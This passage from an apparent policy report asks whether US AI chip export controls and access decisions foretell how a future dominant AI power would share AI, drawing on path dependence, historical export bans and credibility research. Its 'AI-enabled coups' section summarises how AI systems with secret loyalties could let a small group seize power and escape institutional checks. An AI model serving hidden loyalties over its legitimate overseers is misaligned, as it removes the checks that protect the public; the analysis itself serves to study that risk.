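A president can withdraw a regulation, but both houses of Congress have to agree to repeal a statute, and every legislator who blocks the repeal can ask for something in return. Pierson, citing the political scientist Terry Moe, gives another reason political arrangements last. Politicians know that their opponents may soon be in power, so they sometimes design rules that even they will be unable to control later.

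The Jackson–Vanik amendment shows how long such a restriction can last. Congress passed it in the Trade Act of 1974, after the Soviet Union imposed a heavy tax on educated people who wished to emigrate, many of them Jews. The amendment denied normal tariff treatment to communist countries that restricted emigration, although the president could waive it year by year. After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, its people could leave, and in 1994 President Clinton found Russia in full compliance. Congress nevertheless kept Russia under the amendment until December 2012, about twenty years after the emigration restrictions ended.

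Members of Congress had meanwhile found other uses for the Jackson-Vanik amendment, including as leverage in a dispute about American poultry exports. They finally repealed it in 2012 because Russia had joined the World Trade Organization that August, and American exporters stood to lose some of the benefits of Russia's membership while the amendment applied. Even then, Congress combined the repeal with new sanctions on Russians it held responsible for human rights abuses. Repeal became possible when keeping the restriction began to hurt Americans, which fits Pierson's account well.

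For most of those twenty years, however, Russian goods entered the United States at normal tariff rates, so the restriction, though still law, had little effect on trade. If chip controls followed the same pattern, a dominant United States might approve nearly all chip sales to Brazil while keeping the power to block them. Brazil would have the chips but also a reason to avoid annoying Washington. Jackson–Vanik is therefore better evidence that a legal threat of exclusion can outlast its purpose than that actual exclusion can.

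No law like Jackson–Vanik yet covers AI chips, although one of the pending Senate bills would let Congress review licences to sell advanced chips to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The arguments for such measures mostly concern one adversary, and Congress also had one adversary in mind when it passed Jackson–Vanik. When the November rule came out, the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) quoted the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, saying that the best chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy".

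These obstacles would be weaker if China became dominant. Moe argues that politicians bind their successors because they expect to lose elections, and Chinese leaders do not face that prospect. Xi Jinping also does not have to win over a hostile legislature to repeal a law. China could probably reverse a policy of either exclusion or sharing more easily than the United States could.

### Companies and allies that have adapted

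People invest in whatever the rules reward. Pierson cites the economist Douglass North's observation that if institutions reward piracy, people will invest in becoming good pirates. Export controls reward companies for checking their customers. Data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters must now find out who owns a customer, directly or indirectly. The law firm Morrison Foerster advises cloud companies with several sites to consider separating the computers that serve Chinese customers from the rest. A company that has paid for such measures has less to gain from repeal than it had before.

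Some companies also gain from the rules. American cloud companies have an exemption in the five newly restricted countries that their local competitors lack, and they would presumably lobby to keep it after any danger from China had passed. Their interest could help prolong exclusion, but it is weak so far because the exemption dates only from November 2026. Nvidia, a much larger beneficiary of open trade, has lobbied hard against restrictions.

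China's adaptation may matter more. According to Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, persuaded President Trump and the commerce secretary that selling China weaker chips would discourage it from developing its own. If Huang was right, each year of restriction gives China a bigger chip industry and leaves the United States with less to gain from reopening the trade. In the invented example, the benefits of lifting the controls would shrink while the drawbacks grew, making exclusion very hard to end.

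But adaptation can also make a control useless. Chatham House argues that developers can get around any single point of control, citing China's efficient models and widespread smuggling. It also says that countries aligned with Washington are building their own AI systems. Once other countries have alternatives, an American refusal to sell denies them much less, so the rules might survive for decades without keeping anyone out.

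### Routines and threat assessments

Officials usually start from existing controls when they write new ones. In a 2024 rule in the Federal Register, the Bureau cited a threat assessment in which the intelligence agencies said that China was pursuing AI for mass surveillance and intelligent weapons. It then described the October 2022 controls as the response to such risks. The agencies produce this assessment every year, so the Bureau always has a recent one to cite.

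Pierson explains why such beliefs can last. Politics is complicated and gives poor feedback, so people interpret new information to fit what they already believe and tend to filter out what contradicts it. Officials who have spent ten years looking for diverted chips may go on finding dangers in chip exports after the United States has become dominant. They may also be right, since a dominant country would still have reason to worry about terrorists or unsafe AI systems. An outsider would struggle to tell whether the officials were acting out of habit or had a sensible new reason.

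An agency that is slow to lift export controls can be just as slow to enforce or extend them. According to CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026), some former officials describe "chaos" and micromanagement at the Commerce Department under Secretary Howard Lutnick, and allege that it failed to act on evidence of chip smuggling.

### What has lasted since 2022

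The United States has changed presidents once, in January 2025, since the first AI chip controls. The table covers the main laws, agencies and habits, including those that only the Trump administration has handled.

| Element | Did it survive the change of president? | Did an administration reverse its own position? |
|---|---|---|
| Licence requirement for sending the most advanced chips to China (2022) | Yes | No |
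| Controls on chipmaking equipment for China (2022, widened in 2024) | Yes | No |
| Presumption of denial for chips such as the H200 (2023) | Yes, for about a year | Yes, in January 2026 |
| Worldwide licensing under the diffusion framework (January 2025) | No | Partly, with licences for five more countries in November 2026 |
| Control on model weights (January 2025) | No | No |
| Worldwide reach over foreign-made advanced chips (January 2025) | Yes | No |
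| Stop on H20 sales to China (April 2025) | Not tested | Yes, after about three months |
| Extension of the blacklist to affiliates (September 2025) | Not tested | Yes, suspended after about six weeks |
| Control on remote access (November 2026) | Not tested | Not so far |

The strongest evidence that export controls persist is that the United States still bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, as ABC News reports, under a president who has otherwise been willing to allow chip sales in exchange for money. The return of wider licensing in November 2026 is weaker evidence, because either the diffusion framework influenced the government or the government faced the same smuggling problem and chose the same solution.

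The diffusion framework is evidence against persistence, since a legally binding rule covering most of the world lasted only months. Pierson's theory can explain this, because a policy is easy to reverse at the start. The new administration abandoned the framework in the month most of its duties were due to begin, before most companies had reorganised around it.

Other rules in the table were also short-lived. The stop on H20 sales and the extension to affiliates lasted only weeks or months, while the licence requirement for China was more than two years old when Trump returned to office. Increasing returns would produce this pattern, but so would a mixture of popular and unpopular rules, because presidents drop the unpopular ones early and only the popular ones last. The presumption of denial for the H200 does not fit the pattern, because it was more than two years old when the administration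 dropped it.

When the government formally rescinded most of the diffusion framework, a global licensing system, it kept the part that extends American jurisdiction to foreign-made advanced chips going anywhere in the world. Morrison Foerster's lawyers call this combination a major development. Keeping that part would make the system easier to rebuild. Popularity is unlikely to explain why it was kept. The reason might be inertia, or the government may have wanted the global reach for its new control on data centres abroad.

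The record from 2022 to 2026 doesn't show whether the core ban survived because of path dependence or because interests stayed the same. The rivalry with China lasted throughout, so both explanations predict that the ban would survive. Testing them would require a period in which the fear of China had faded but the law had stayed the same, and there has not been one.

### How long agencies last

People who expect exclusion to continue often assume that government agencies rarely disappear. A 1976 study by the political scientist Herbert Kaufman seemed to support them, reporting that of 175 federal organisations that existed in 1923, 148 were still there fifty years later.

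David Lewis challenged this in *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002). Kaufman had looked at two dates, so he missed every agency that appeared and vanished between them. Lewis followed the agencies that the federal government created after 1946 and found that 62% of them no longer existed by 1997. Political turnover was one of the main causes, as an agency was more likely to close when its opponents came to power.

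Lewis's finding is a good reason not to treat the Bureau as permanent, but export licensing does not depend on any one organisation. Congress created the peacetime system with the Export Control Act of 1949. The Commerce Department later moved the work between offices, set up a separate bureau for it in 1987 and gave that bureau its present name in 2002, and licensing continued throughout. The finding would weaken the case for persistence more if closing an agency usually ended its functions too.

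### The same rule with a different use

Officials can also keep a rule in force but use it for another purpose, which the political scientist Kathleen Thelen calls conversion. For example, exporting an H200 chip to China still requires a licence, as it did under President Biden. The government used this requirement to keep the chip out of China in 2024, but by 2026 was using it to collect a 25 per cent charge.

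The licensing system makes it easier for a hegemon to exclude other countries, charge them, favour friends or attach safety conditions. A president who wished to share could even use it to direct chips to countries that could not otherwise afford them.

Governments can also deliberately abandon an established path. Pierson concedes this in a footnote, citing Britain's official shift to metric measurements, which scattered private decisions could hardly have achieved, but warns against exaggerating such cases. Still, a state dominant enough to exclude everyone else could presumably change its own export rules if its leaders wanted to make the effort.

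### Who wrote the November rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the licensing agency, announced in a press release that the remote access rule of November 2026 was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's staff for security policy. Agencies rarely disown a rule in their own press releases. The announcement counts against the view that habits inside the bureau drive the controls, because in that case the bureau should have been pressing for the rule.

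The background was a dispute over Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Caputo and Curi, who spoke to six high-level sources, report that President Trump approved action against suspected diversion in May, in August and on 5 November. Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary who runs the Bureau, resisted. Lutnick was the only holdout at the November meeting, where he warned of a trade war with China. After Trump had decided, Lutnick offered to "develop some options and come back", but six days later nothing had happened.

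The Commerce Department denied that the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had confronted Lutnick. In a joint statement with the Justice Department, it said it had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024. Trump acknowledged the tension, suggested that Lutnick may have wanted to protect relations with China, and said he understood both sides.

The rule came out within days of Huang's resignation from Nvidia over his ties to a Chinese executive who had led Megaspeed. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. A scandal that produced a lasting control on remote computing would be the kind of contingent first event Mahoney describes, but this one probably affected when the rule came out more than whether it did. The rule runs to 132 pages, a lot to write in a few days, and the House had already passed a bill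 to control remote access.

The episode is evidence against one version of path dependence, in which a bureaucracy keeps extending its own controls. The people who ran the agency were holding the controls back, and officials closer to the president went around them. The episode is weaker evidence against a version in which existing law keeps controls in place. The Treasury and the National Security Council still used the 2018 Act, the Bureau's list of embargoed countries and the Bureau's power to skip public comment. Earlier governments had left them a legal basis for excluding countries, so they didn't need to create one.

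A later president could loosen the controls in the same way, over the Commerce Department's objections. That would be enough to undo the November rule but not the chip bills now before Congress, if they become law.

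## What dominance and AGI would change

A future hegemon could have the same leaders, laws and aims as the United States has today and still treat other countries differently, because dominance would change what it gained or lost by sharing AI. Dominance would remove reasons for sharing as well as reasons for withholding, so the power shift is not a reason to expect a more generous hegemon, though some people take it as one.

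### What a hegemon would gain and lose by sharing

Economic growth is the best reason to expect more generosity. Paying $1,000 a year to everyone outside the United States would now cost nearly $8 trillion, roughly a quarter of American annual output. If AI made the American economy a hundred times larger, the same payments would cost about 0.25% of its output. The end of the AI race would also weaken the military case for restricting exports to China.

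But growth would make penalties trivial too. Patell and Guest therefore suggest that an escrow, in which a third party holds American assets as a guarantee of good behaviour, should include things that growth can't make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. They also suggest housing many American AI chips in a country that could seize or destroy them. That risk would make the American promise believable, although some officials now oppose foreign data centres because the host might seize them.

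Reputation would probably restrain a hegemon less than it restrains the United States now. Voters might forgive a president who broke a promise to foreigners if the country gained. Other governments can usually punish a broken promise because the state that broke it will need something from them later, but a hegemon might need very little. Patell and Guest think a hegemon would still lose something by ruling as a tyrant rather than as a "beacon of prosperity", but probably not enough to make its promises credible.

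A hegemon would also need partners less. The United States now relies on Dutch chipmaking machines, Taiwanese factories, foreign military bases and paying customers. Amodei's proposed coalition would depend less on other countries' support once its adversaries had given up. A country that gets good terms today because it is useful could lose them even if American goodwill stayed the same.

A dominant AI power might still have some fear of punishment. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes an essay by the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that AGI would not end mutual vulnerability to nuclear weapons. A well-prepared nuclear power could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep systems off computer networks, and nobody could test a disarming attack under real conditions. Even a state with a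 huge economic and conventional military lead could not safely invade such a country. This would limit what a hegemon could do to China or Russia, but it would not help Brazil, which has no nuclear weapons. Nor would any country threaten nuclear war over the price of medicines.

Fearon also expects AGI to make it easier for individuals and small groups to build biological, chemical and radiological weapons. A hegemon without a rival state would therefore still have a reason to keep its strongest models from foreigners. Sharing capability could also create a new rival. A dominant power would probably find it much easier to share income and medicines, but still dangerous to share capability. Export controls mainly restrict capability, which is where the argument that a hegemon could safely be generous is weakest.

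### When exclusion today predicts exclusion later

An observer can learn little from a refusal to share if the state would have lost a lot by sharing, because even a fairly generous state would have refused. But if the state refused even though the other country's help was valuable, it probably places little value on that country having AI.

A simple model with invented numbers makes this more precise. Suppose a state shares AI if the value it places on others having it, plus the worth of their help, is greater than what it loses by sharing. An observer can't see the value the state places on others having AI, and treats every number from 0 to 10 as equally likely. Once the state is dominant, it will lose 2 by sharing and will need nobody's help. It will then withhold AI only if that value is below 2, which has a probability of 20% before the observer has seen any policy.

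| Decision today | Cost of sharing today | Worth of the other country's help | What the observer can infer about the value placed on sharing | Probability of withholding later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None observed | – | – | Nothing | 20% |
| Refuses a rival | 8 | 0 | Below 8 | 25% |
| Refuses a useful neutral country | 5 | 2 | Below 3 | 67% |
| Supplies a rival | 8 | 0 | Above 8 | 0% |
| Supplies a very useful neutral country | 5 | 4 | Above 1 | 11% |

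Refusing the rival raises the forecast of withholding by only 5 points, because most states would have refused. Refusing the neutral country raises it by 47 points. Supplying a country is weak evidence of generosity when that country's help is very useful to the supplier.

The model assumes that the state values every country's access equally. If the state dislikes China and likes Brazil, its treatment of China is an even worse guide to how it would treat Brazil. The forecast also depends on how much the state would lose by sharing once it is dominant. If sharing involved no loss, every state in the model would share, whatever it had done before. If the loss were still 3 or more, a state that had refused the neutral country would certainly withhold access.

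The November 2026 rule may be an example of excluding useful countries. Malaysia packages and tests many of the world's chips, and Brazil has large deposits of rare earths, yet both now face the new licence requirement. But Washington could still grant the licences, and American officials may think the risk of diversion to China makes sharing with these countries more harmful. If they put that harm at 7 rather than 5, a refusal would raise the forecast only to 40%. A foreign official would need to know how seriously Washington takes the risk of smuggling before concluding much from the rule.

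The June 2026 controls on Fable 5 went further and shut out people who were already helping. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its release, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, including Britons and Anthropic's own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the commerce secretary's letter warned of use by military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia.

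Barring Britons because of what Russians might do suggests that the government placed little value on British access. However, the order lasted only 18 days, until the Commerce Department ended it on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). The department may have believed that any delay was extremely dangerous and that a worldwide ban was the quickest order to write. The episode is better evidence of how the government acts when alarmed than of how it would treat Britain if it had nothing to fear.

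### Power and the credibility of promises

A state close to dominance might offer other countries access to AI if they accepted its terms. Those countries would have to judge whether it would keep the bargain or make more demands later. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, argue that power makes such promises harder to believe. A strong state's threats are credible because it can carry them out, but the same power gives a country that gives in reason to worry about further demands.

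They tested this in March 2018 on a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans, who advised the US government in an imaginary crisis set in 2025. In the scenario, China demanded recognition of its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. China's leader promised peaceful relations but threatened "active measures" if the United States refused. They randomly varied whether China or the United States had military superiority in the region, and whether China had kept a 2020 agreement to divide the Paracel Islands with Vietnam or had pressed Vietnam for further concessions.

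| Participants' judgment | Effect of Chinese superiority | Effect of a record of restraint |
|---|---|---|
| China will leave US forces alone if the United States concedes (five-point scale) | −0.18 | +0.34 |
| China will carry out its threat if the United States refuses (five-point scale) | +0.40 | About 0 |
| The United States should resist the demand (four-point scale) | −0.18 | −0.29 |

Participants found a strong China's threat more believable than a weak China's, and its promise less believable. The effect on the promise was about half as large as the effect on the threat. A record of restraint made the promise more believable without making the threat less believable, and participants became about 13% less willing to resist. The researchers found no sign that restraint helped a strong China more or less than a weak one.

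These effects are statistically clear but small. China's record accounted for about 2% of the variation in participants' trust in its promise, and its power accounted for less than 1%. The experiment concerned military superiority in one region, which is much less than hegemony. It also cannot show whether strong states actually break more promises.

Cebul and colleagues give two reasons why a record of restraint should reassure others. Losing a good reputation would hurt a state in later negotiations, and past restraint suggests that its aims are limited. A hegemon would have fewer negotiations to worry about, so its reputation would matter less. Its past restraint would still be useful evidence of its aims for as long as those aims lasted. Bismarck's Germany shows that such reassurance can be temporary. Bismarck took no Austrian territory after defeating Austria, and his treaties helped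 delay an alliance between France and Russia for decades, but his successors undid this work.

Libya is a more worrying case for a country considering a stronger state's terms. Before Libya dismantled its nuclear programme in 2003, its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, sought and received American assurances against regime change. In 2011 the United States intervened militarily against his government anyway. Pauly (2025) writes in *The Art of Coercion* that strong states get their way through coercion only about a third of the time, and thinks targets often resist because they expect punishment even if they comply.

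By this reasoning, a foreign government should care less about how strict American export policy is than about whether Washington keeps to its terms once someone has met them. Washington's record on AI is not very good. The government stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 to China even though the chip met the 2023 limits. Anthropic worked with the government on testing Fable 5 and received the ban three days after releasing it. Both companies are American, though, and officials could reasonably say that Nvidia had exploited a loophole. Even so, an exporter with strict, stable rules could have a better reputation for restraint than one with generous rules that kept changing.

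### Would a leading state tie itself to institutions?

The political scientist G. John Ikenberry thinks strong states can make themselves trustworthy. In *After Victory* (2001), he studies the settlements after the major wars that ended in 1815, 1918 and 1945. The winner of such a war could try to dominate weaker states, but they would resist, and enforcing obedience takes a lot of resources. The winner may do better by joining institutions that limit its own power. Weaker states then have less reason to fear that it will dominate or abandon them, and in return they accept its leadership. The resulting order may still serve the winner's interests after its lead has faded. Ikenberry considers the American-led order after 1945, including NATO and the Bretton Woods economic institutions, the strongest example.

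Rosato rejects this kind of reassurance in his Belfer Center brief because nobody can force powerful states to obey the rules they establish. He adds that the United Nations and its predecessors neither explicitly required members to renounce force nor allowed penalties against those who broke the rules. That claim is too strong, because the UN Charter requires members to refrain from the threat or use of force and lets the Security Council impose sanctions. But the United States can veto any sanctions against itself, so Rosato is right that the Council can't hold the strongest states to the rules.

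In Ikenberry's bargain, the leader keeps its side without being forced to, because it finds that winning consent takes less effort than coercion and it expects to need the institutions when it is weaker. A decisive strategic advantage would remove both reasons, since coercion would take little effort and the leader would not expect to weaken. Ikenberry's argument is therefore a better guide to how a hegemon would behave if its lead were large but temporary, and Rosato's is better if the lead were permanent.

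The best time for a leader to bind itself is before it becomes dominant, while it still needs other countries' consent. Present American policy does little to bind the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security can change its AI rules without public comment, and the rules give foreign governments no say in who gets chips. The government had not published its June order to Anthropic when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) analysed it. If the United States won't give its partners a say now, when it needs them, they have some reason to doubt that it would later. This evidence is modest, because a government in a race may want to be able to change its rules quickly, whatever it plans to do afterwards.

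Domestic institutions might not constrain a hegemon much better. Patell and Guest examine a 2014 bill that would have required the president to consult Congress before a significant armed conflict, defined as combat involving members of the armed forces and lasting more than a week. An attack with weapons designed by AI might involve no soldiers and be over in a day. Congress never passed the bill, and existing law has gaps too. The Obama administration argued that its 2011 air strikes in Libya were not "hostilities" that would trigger a 60-day limit. In extraordinary circumstances, a president can also report covert action to just eight members of Congress. Congress could keep all its formal powers and still learn of an attack too late to prevent it.

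### Lock-in

AGI could also make some institutions last far longer than any in history. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed set of goals, and an institution that competently pursued them, for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years.

Human institutions change partly because their founders die and later members disagree about what the founders wanted. An institution run by AI systems could store its goals digitally in many places and use error correction to repair damaged copies. It could also keep copies of its original AI systems, consult them in disputes about what the goals meant, and use them to check that newer systems still had the same aims. If loyal AI systems did all its work, it would have no human workers who might rebel. It would still need protection from outside enemies,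 which a hegemon could provide.

All this depends on being able to give AI systems stable goals. Patell and Guest describe a related scheme, in which each AI system would refuse to help build a successor unless the successor also respected other countries' sovereignty. They think this would be extremely hard to build, because developers still can't make AI systems refuse requests reliably. They also warn that the same technology could preserve badly chosen or malicious principles.

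Lock-in would make present policy a much better predictor over long periods. With the flip probability of 0.2 from the earlier worked example, the persistence factor after ten changes of leadership is only 0.006. If the state instead locked in its aims after the first change, so that each later change had a 0.001 probability of flipping them, the factor after ten changes would be 0.59.

If 2026 export policy reveals little about American aims in 2030, it will reveal just as little about an institution that locks in those aims for a million years. Its founders would also choose what to preserve. They might keep a ban on sharing model weights, a promise of cheap medicines for everyone, or a constitution that lets later generations decide.

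Without a deliberate lock-in, AGI might make existing policy easier to change. If AI systems could redesign a company's compliance procedures in an afternoon, the effort put into the old ones would no longer be much of a reason to keep export controls.

### AI-enabled coups

Export policy would be a much worse guide if AI let a few people escape the institutions that made the policy. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate. Soldiers can refuse to fire and civil servants can refuse to work, so even a dictator has a reason to keep them content. AI systems that could do those jobs would remove this check.

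Davidson and colleagues identify three ways AI could make a coup easier. A head of state could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to one person. Someone inside an AI company could build secret loyalties into systems that the government and the army later adopt. Or a small group could get exclusive access to AI that is far better than everyone else's at planning, persuasion, hacking or weapons design.

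A coup would remove the checks that give reason to expect American policy to continue. Congress couldn't protect a statute from people who ignored Congress, and a president who no longer needed votes could disregard the supporters whose interests had shaped earlier policy. If the new rulers had no connection with the people who wrote today's controls, the persistence factor would be zero. An official who gave such a coup a 20% probability, and otherwise expected a factor of 0.6, should use 0.48 (80% of 0.6).

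If a sitting president seized power, the president's own record would become more informative, and the record of Congress and the agencies less so. President Trump's decision to sell H200 chips to China would then be a better guide than the bipartisan bills to restrict them. In China a few people already make such decisions, so a seizure of power by its present leader would change the forecast less. If the new rulers came from an AI company, that company's past treatment of its foreign customers would be a better guide than government export policy.

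A handful of people might also seize power in a coup just before a lock-in. Their aims could then last indefinitely, and the export rules their predecessors wrote would be almost no help in predicting those aims.

### Who gets the strongest models

AI companies already decide who may use their most powerful systems. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software that the company would not release it to the public. About 50 organisations got access through Project Glasswing, on condition that they used the model for defence. They included Amazon Web Services, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, according to Capacity's *Anthropic takes Project Glasswing to critical infrastructure operators in 15 countries* (2026). All four are based in the United States.

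Anthropic soon proposed giving about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, but the White House objected, according to Security Boulevard's *White House Pushes Back Against Anthropic's Mythos Expansion* (2026). The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reported that officials worried about security and whether there was enough computing power.

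On 2 June the company went ahead with a larger expansion, to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes several weeks of close collaboration with the US government and others beforehand. Each new member had to meet security requirements, and Anthropic estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

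Anthropic did not name the new members. The Financial Times, citing an unnamed source, listed 15 foreign countries: Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom, eight countries in continental Europe, India, Japan and South Korea (reported in Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners*). All but India and Switzerland were among the eighteen close allies that the Biden administration's diffusion framework had favoured. The 15 included none of the five countries that came under the new licence requirement in November.

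A private company and two very different administrations thus divided countries in nearly the same way. The government may have influenced Anthropic's choice, or Anthropic may have looked for organisations that were secure and important to the world's software and found most of them in rich American allies. Either way, the diffusion framework would have given a Brazilian official some warning that Brazil might not be among the first to get access to a dangerous model.

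Brazil still benefits from Glasswing. Many of the new members maintain software used all over the world, and by June the original partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Fixing such flaws makes users in Brazil safer too, even if nobody there has used the model. This shares the model's benefits without sharing its capability, and it happened largely because an attack on widely used software could hurt everyone, including Americans.

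Anthropic's control over access depended on the government's consent. The June expansion helped push the company toward conflict with the administration, according to a Washington Post report described in Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos*. The order barring foreigners came ten days later. Anthropic switched off both models the order covered, but some Glasswing members could still use the older Mythos Preview, as Techzine reported.

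On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). On the same day OpenAI said that, at the administration's request, it would first offer its new model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. Wingrove and Metz call the order to Anthropic the most significant American intervention yet in an AI company's operations. Anthropic objected to how the government had acted, but accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent legal process.

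Company policy may therefore be the better guide when the government is willing to leave access alone, and government policy the better guide when a model alarms officials. The models that would make a country dominant would probably alarm them a good deal. If so, the June order could be more relevant to a future dominant power than the chip rules, even though it lasted less than three weeks.

According to Fortune (2026), Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, said that others can unplug infrastructure they control, and a German member of the European Parliament urged the EU to work with middle powers such as Canada and Singapore. If such countries build competitive AI, a dominant United States would have less power to exclude them and more reason to bargain with them.

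Countries could also rely on open-weight models from China, which nobody can switch off once people have downloaded them. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 in an evening because customers used it on computers the company controlled. A country that has a model's weights and enough chips to run them can keep using that model however the developer's incentives change, but it would still depend on others for the next one.

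## Earlier technological leads and what exclusion predicted

No state has dominated the world through AI, but states that led in other technologies have restricted access to them and later relaxed the restrictions. Britain banned the export of its textile machines. The United States held back nuclear knowledge, accurate satellite navigation and, in early 2021, Covid-19 vaccines. Foreign officials could have based forecasts on those restrictions, much as the official in Brasília might base one on the November rule, and the record shows how such forecasts would have turned out.

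It also matters why a leader relaxed its export restrictions. If Britain sold its machines because Belgium was selling similar ones, its conduct is a poor guide to how a hegemon without rivals would behave. The same applies if Britain gave up the ban because smuggling had already made it ineffective. Generosity is the motive most likely to persist once a leader has no rivals.

### British machines and skilled workers

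In 1696 Parliament banned the export of machines for making silk stockings. Over the next ninety years it extended the ban to equipment for the cotton, wool, iron and steel industries. A notice in The Gazette, the government's newspaper, shows that the law covered even models and plans. From 1718 Parliament also passed laws to keep skilled workers at home. Another notice describes the offence of enticing a clockmaker or metalworker to a foreign country.

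Britain meanwhile sold its cloth to anyone who would buy it. In this report's terms for AI, it sold the benefits of its technology but withheld the capability.

By 1815 Britain had defeated Napoleon and led the world in industry and at sea. An observer then would have seen bans more than a century old and expected them to continue. That forecast would have been wrong about skilled workers by 1824, when Britain let them emigrate, but the ban on exporting the most valuable machines lasted until 1843.

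Parliament repealed the emigration laws in 1824, after the MP Joseph Hume presented a committee's findings on skilled workers and machinery, which appear in Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. *The Industrial Revolution*, an older history, explains that ministers who followed Adam Smith thought it unjust to restrict anyone's freedom to move. They acted on principle, but for the sake of British workers rather than the countries that wanted to hire them.

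The ban on exporting machines made little sense once the people who built them could leave. William Huskisson, the minister responsible for trade, made this point in 1825, but according to Hansard he would not propose repeal while manufacturers were so alarmed. The ban lasted another 18 years and, like the Jackson–Vanik amendment, remained in force after much of the original reason for it had gone.

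Officials loosened the ban on machinery exports through licences. By 1841 steam engines and most tools could leave freely, machines for the early stages of spinning needed a licence, and machines for the later stages remained illegal to export. A speech in Hansard's *Exportation of Machinery* gives the official value of machinery exports as about £60,000 in 1831 and £387,000 in 1840. Smugglers took out much of the rest. Machine-makers reported that smuggling the equipment for a whole cotton mill added about 25 per cent to its price. One exporter shipped 500 cutters for finishing woollen cloth by declaring them as tools for chopping animal feed. Another was refused a licence and told the Board of Trade that the machine would be out of the country within 24 hours anyway.

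William Gladstone, then president of the Board of Trade, asked the Commons to repeal the ban in August 1843. Part of his case, recorded in Hansard's *House Of Commons*, was that repeal would make foreign goods at most half a per cent cheaper. Foreign machines as good as British ones cost 20 to 30 per cent more, but carriage and import duties would use up most of that difference. A foreign manufacturer would therefore save perhaps 5 to 10 per cent on machinery, which made up only about 5 per cent of the value of the finished goods. Belgium's exports of machinery had risen from £69,000 in 1834 to £236,000 in 1838, though 1838 was a year of unusual speculation. Gladstone had just met an Italian buyer who had placed orders in Belgium because of the British law.

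In the House of Lords, Earl Stanhope protested that repealing the ban would give foreigners "an advantage which this country ought to retain for its own manufactures". According to Hansard, he also proposed enforcing the ban by requiring machine-makers to tell officials who their customers were. Lord Dalhousie, speaking for the government, thought enforcement impossible and quoted a witness who claimed that he could export Edinburgh Castle in pieces. Parliament lifted the ban that month.

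This is the only one of the four cases in which a leader opened most of the capability to everyone. It did so for money, and after the secret had escaped. Jeremy (1977), in *Damming the Flood*, found from the Board of Trade's own records that the policy had become increasingly contradictory and unenforceable. British manufacturers were also confident that they could keep their lead without the policy. Juhász (2014) quotes two who wrote in 1786 that they did not fear competition even if foreigners obtained the machines, because Britain had more experience using them.

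The United States now does much of what Stanhope proposed by requiring exporters and data centres to investigate their customers. A blog post, *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, points out that British smugglers could buy insurance against discovery, whereas many foreign firms today make an extra effort to obey American rules. Leaks eventually made Britain's ban pointless, but a modern leader could probably keep its controls effective for longer.

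### American nuclear secrecy

Britain and the United States agreed in 1943 to pool their work on nuclear weapons, and British scientists helped build the first bombs. Congress then passed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which forbade exchanging information with other countries, including Britain, even about industrial uses of nuclear energy. Anyone who passed on secret data with intent to injure the United States could face execution.

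The exclusion of Britain may have been partly a mistake. The 1943 agreement was secret, and Senator Brien McMahon, who had sponsored the Act, told Winston Churchill in 1952 that there would have been no such law if the senators had seen the agreement, according to *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. If so, a British official who read the Act as a considered judgment about Britain would have read too much into it. But ignorance of the agreement can't explain why the exclusion lasted. Britain hoped for renewed co-operation when it tested its own bomb in October 1952, but the United States refused. UK Defence Journal reports that the two countries continued to exchange only non-critical information.

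Unlike today's chip rules, the Act set a condition for ending the exclusion. Once Congress declared that effective and enforceable international safeguards existed, the United States would share industrial knowledge with countries that shared theirs. In June 1946 the American government proposed that an international authority take over the most dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, under which the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working and then given them up. The offer may have been generous, or the Americans may have expected a refusal. The safeguards never came about in the form the Act required, and the US Code still forbids sharing secret nuclear data until they do, with an exception for approved agreements (*42 USC 2161*). An end condition gives other countries little assurance if a rival's refusal can postpone it for eighty years.

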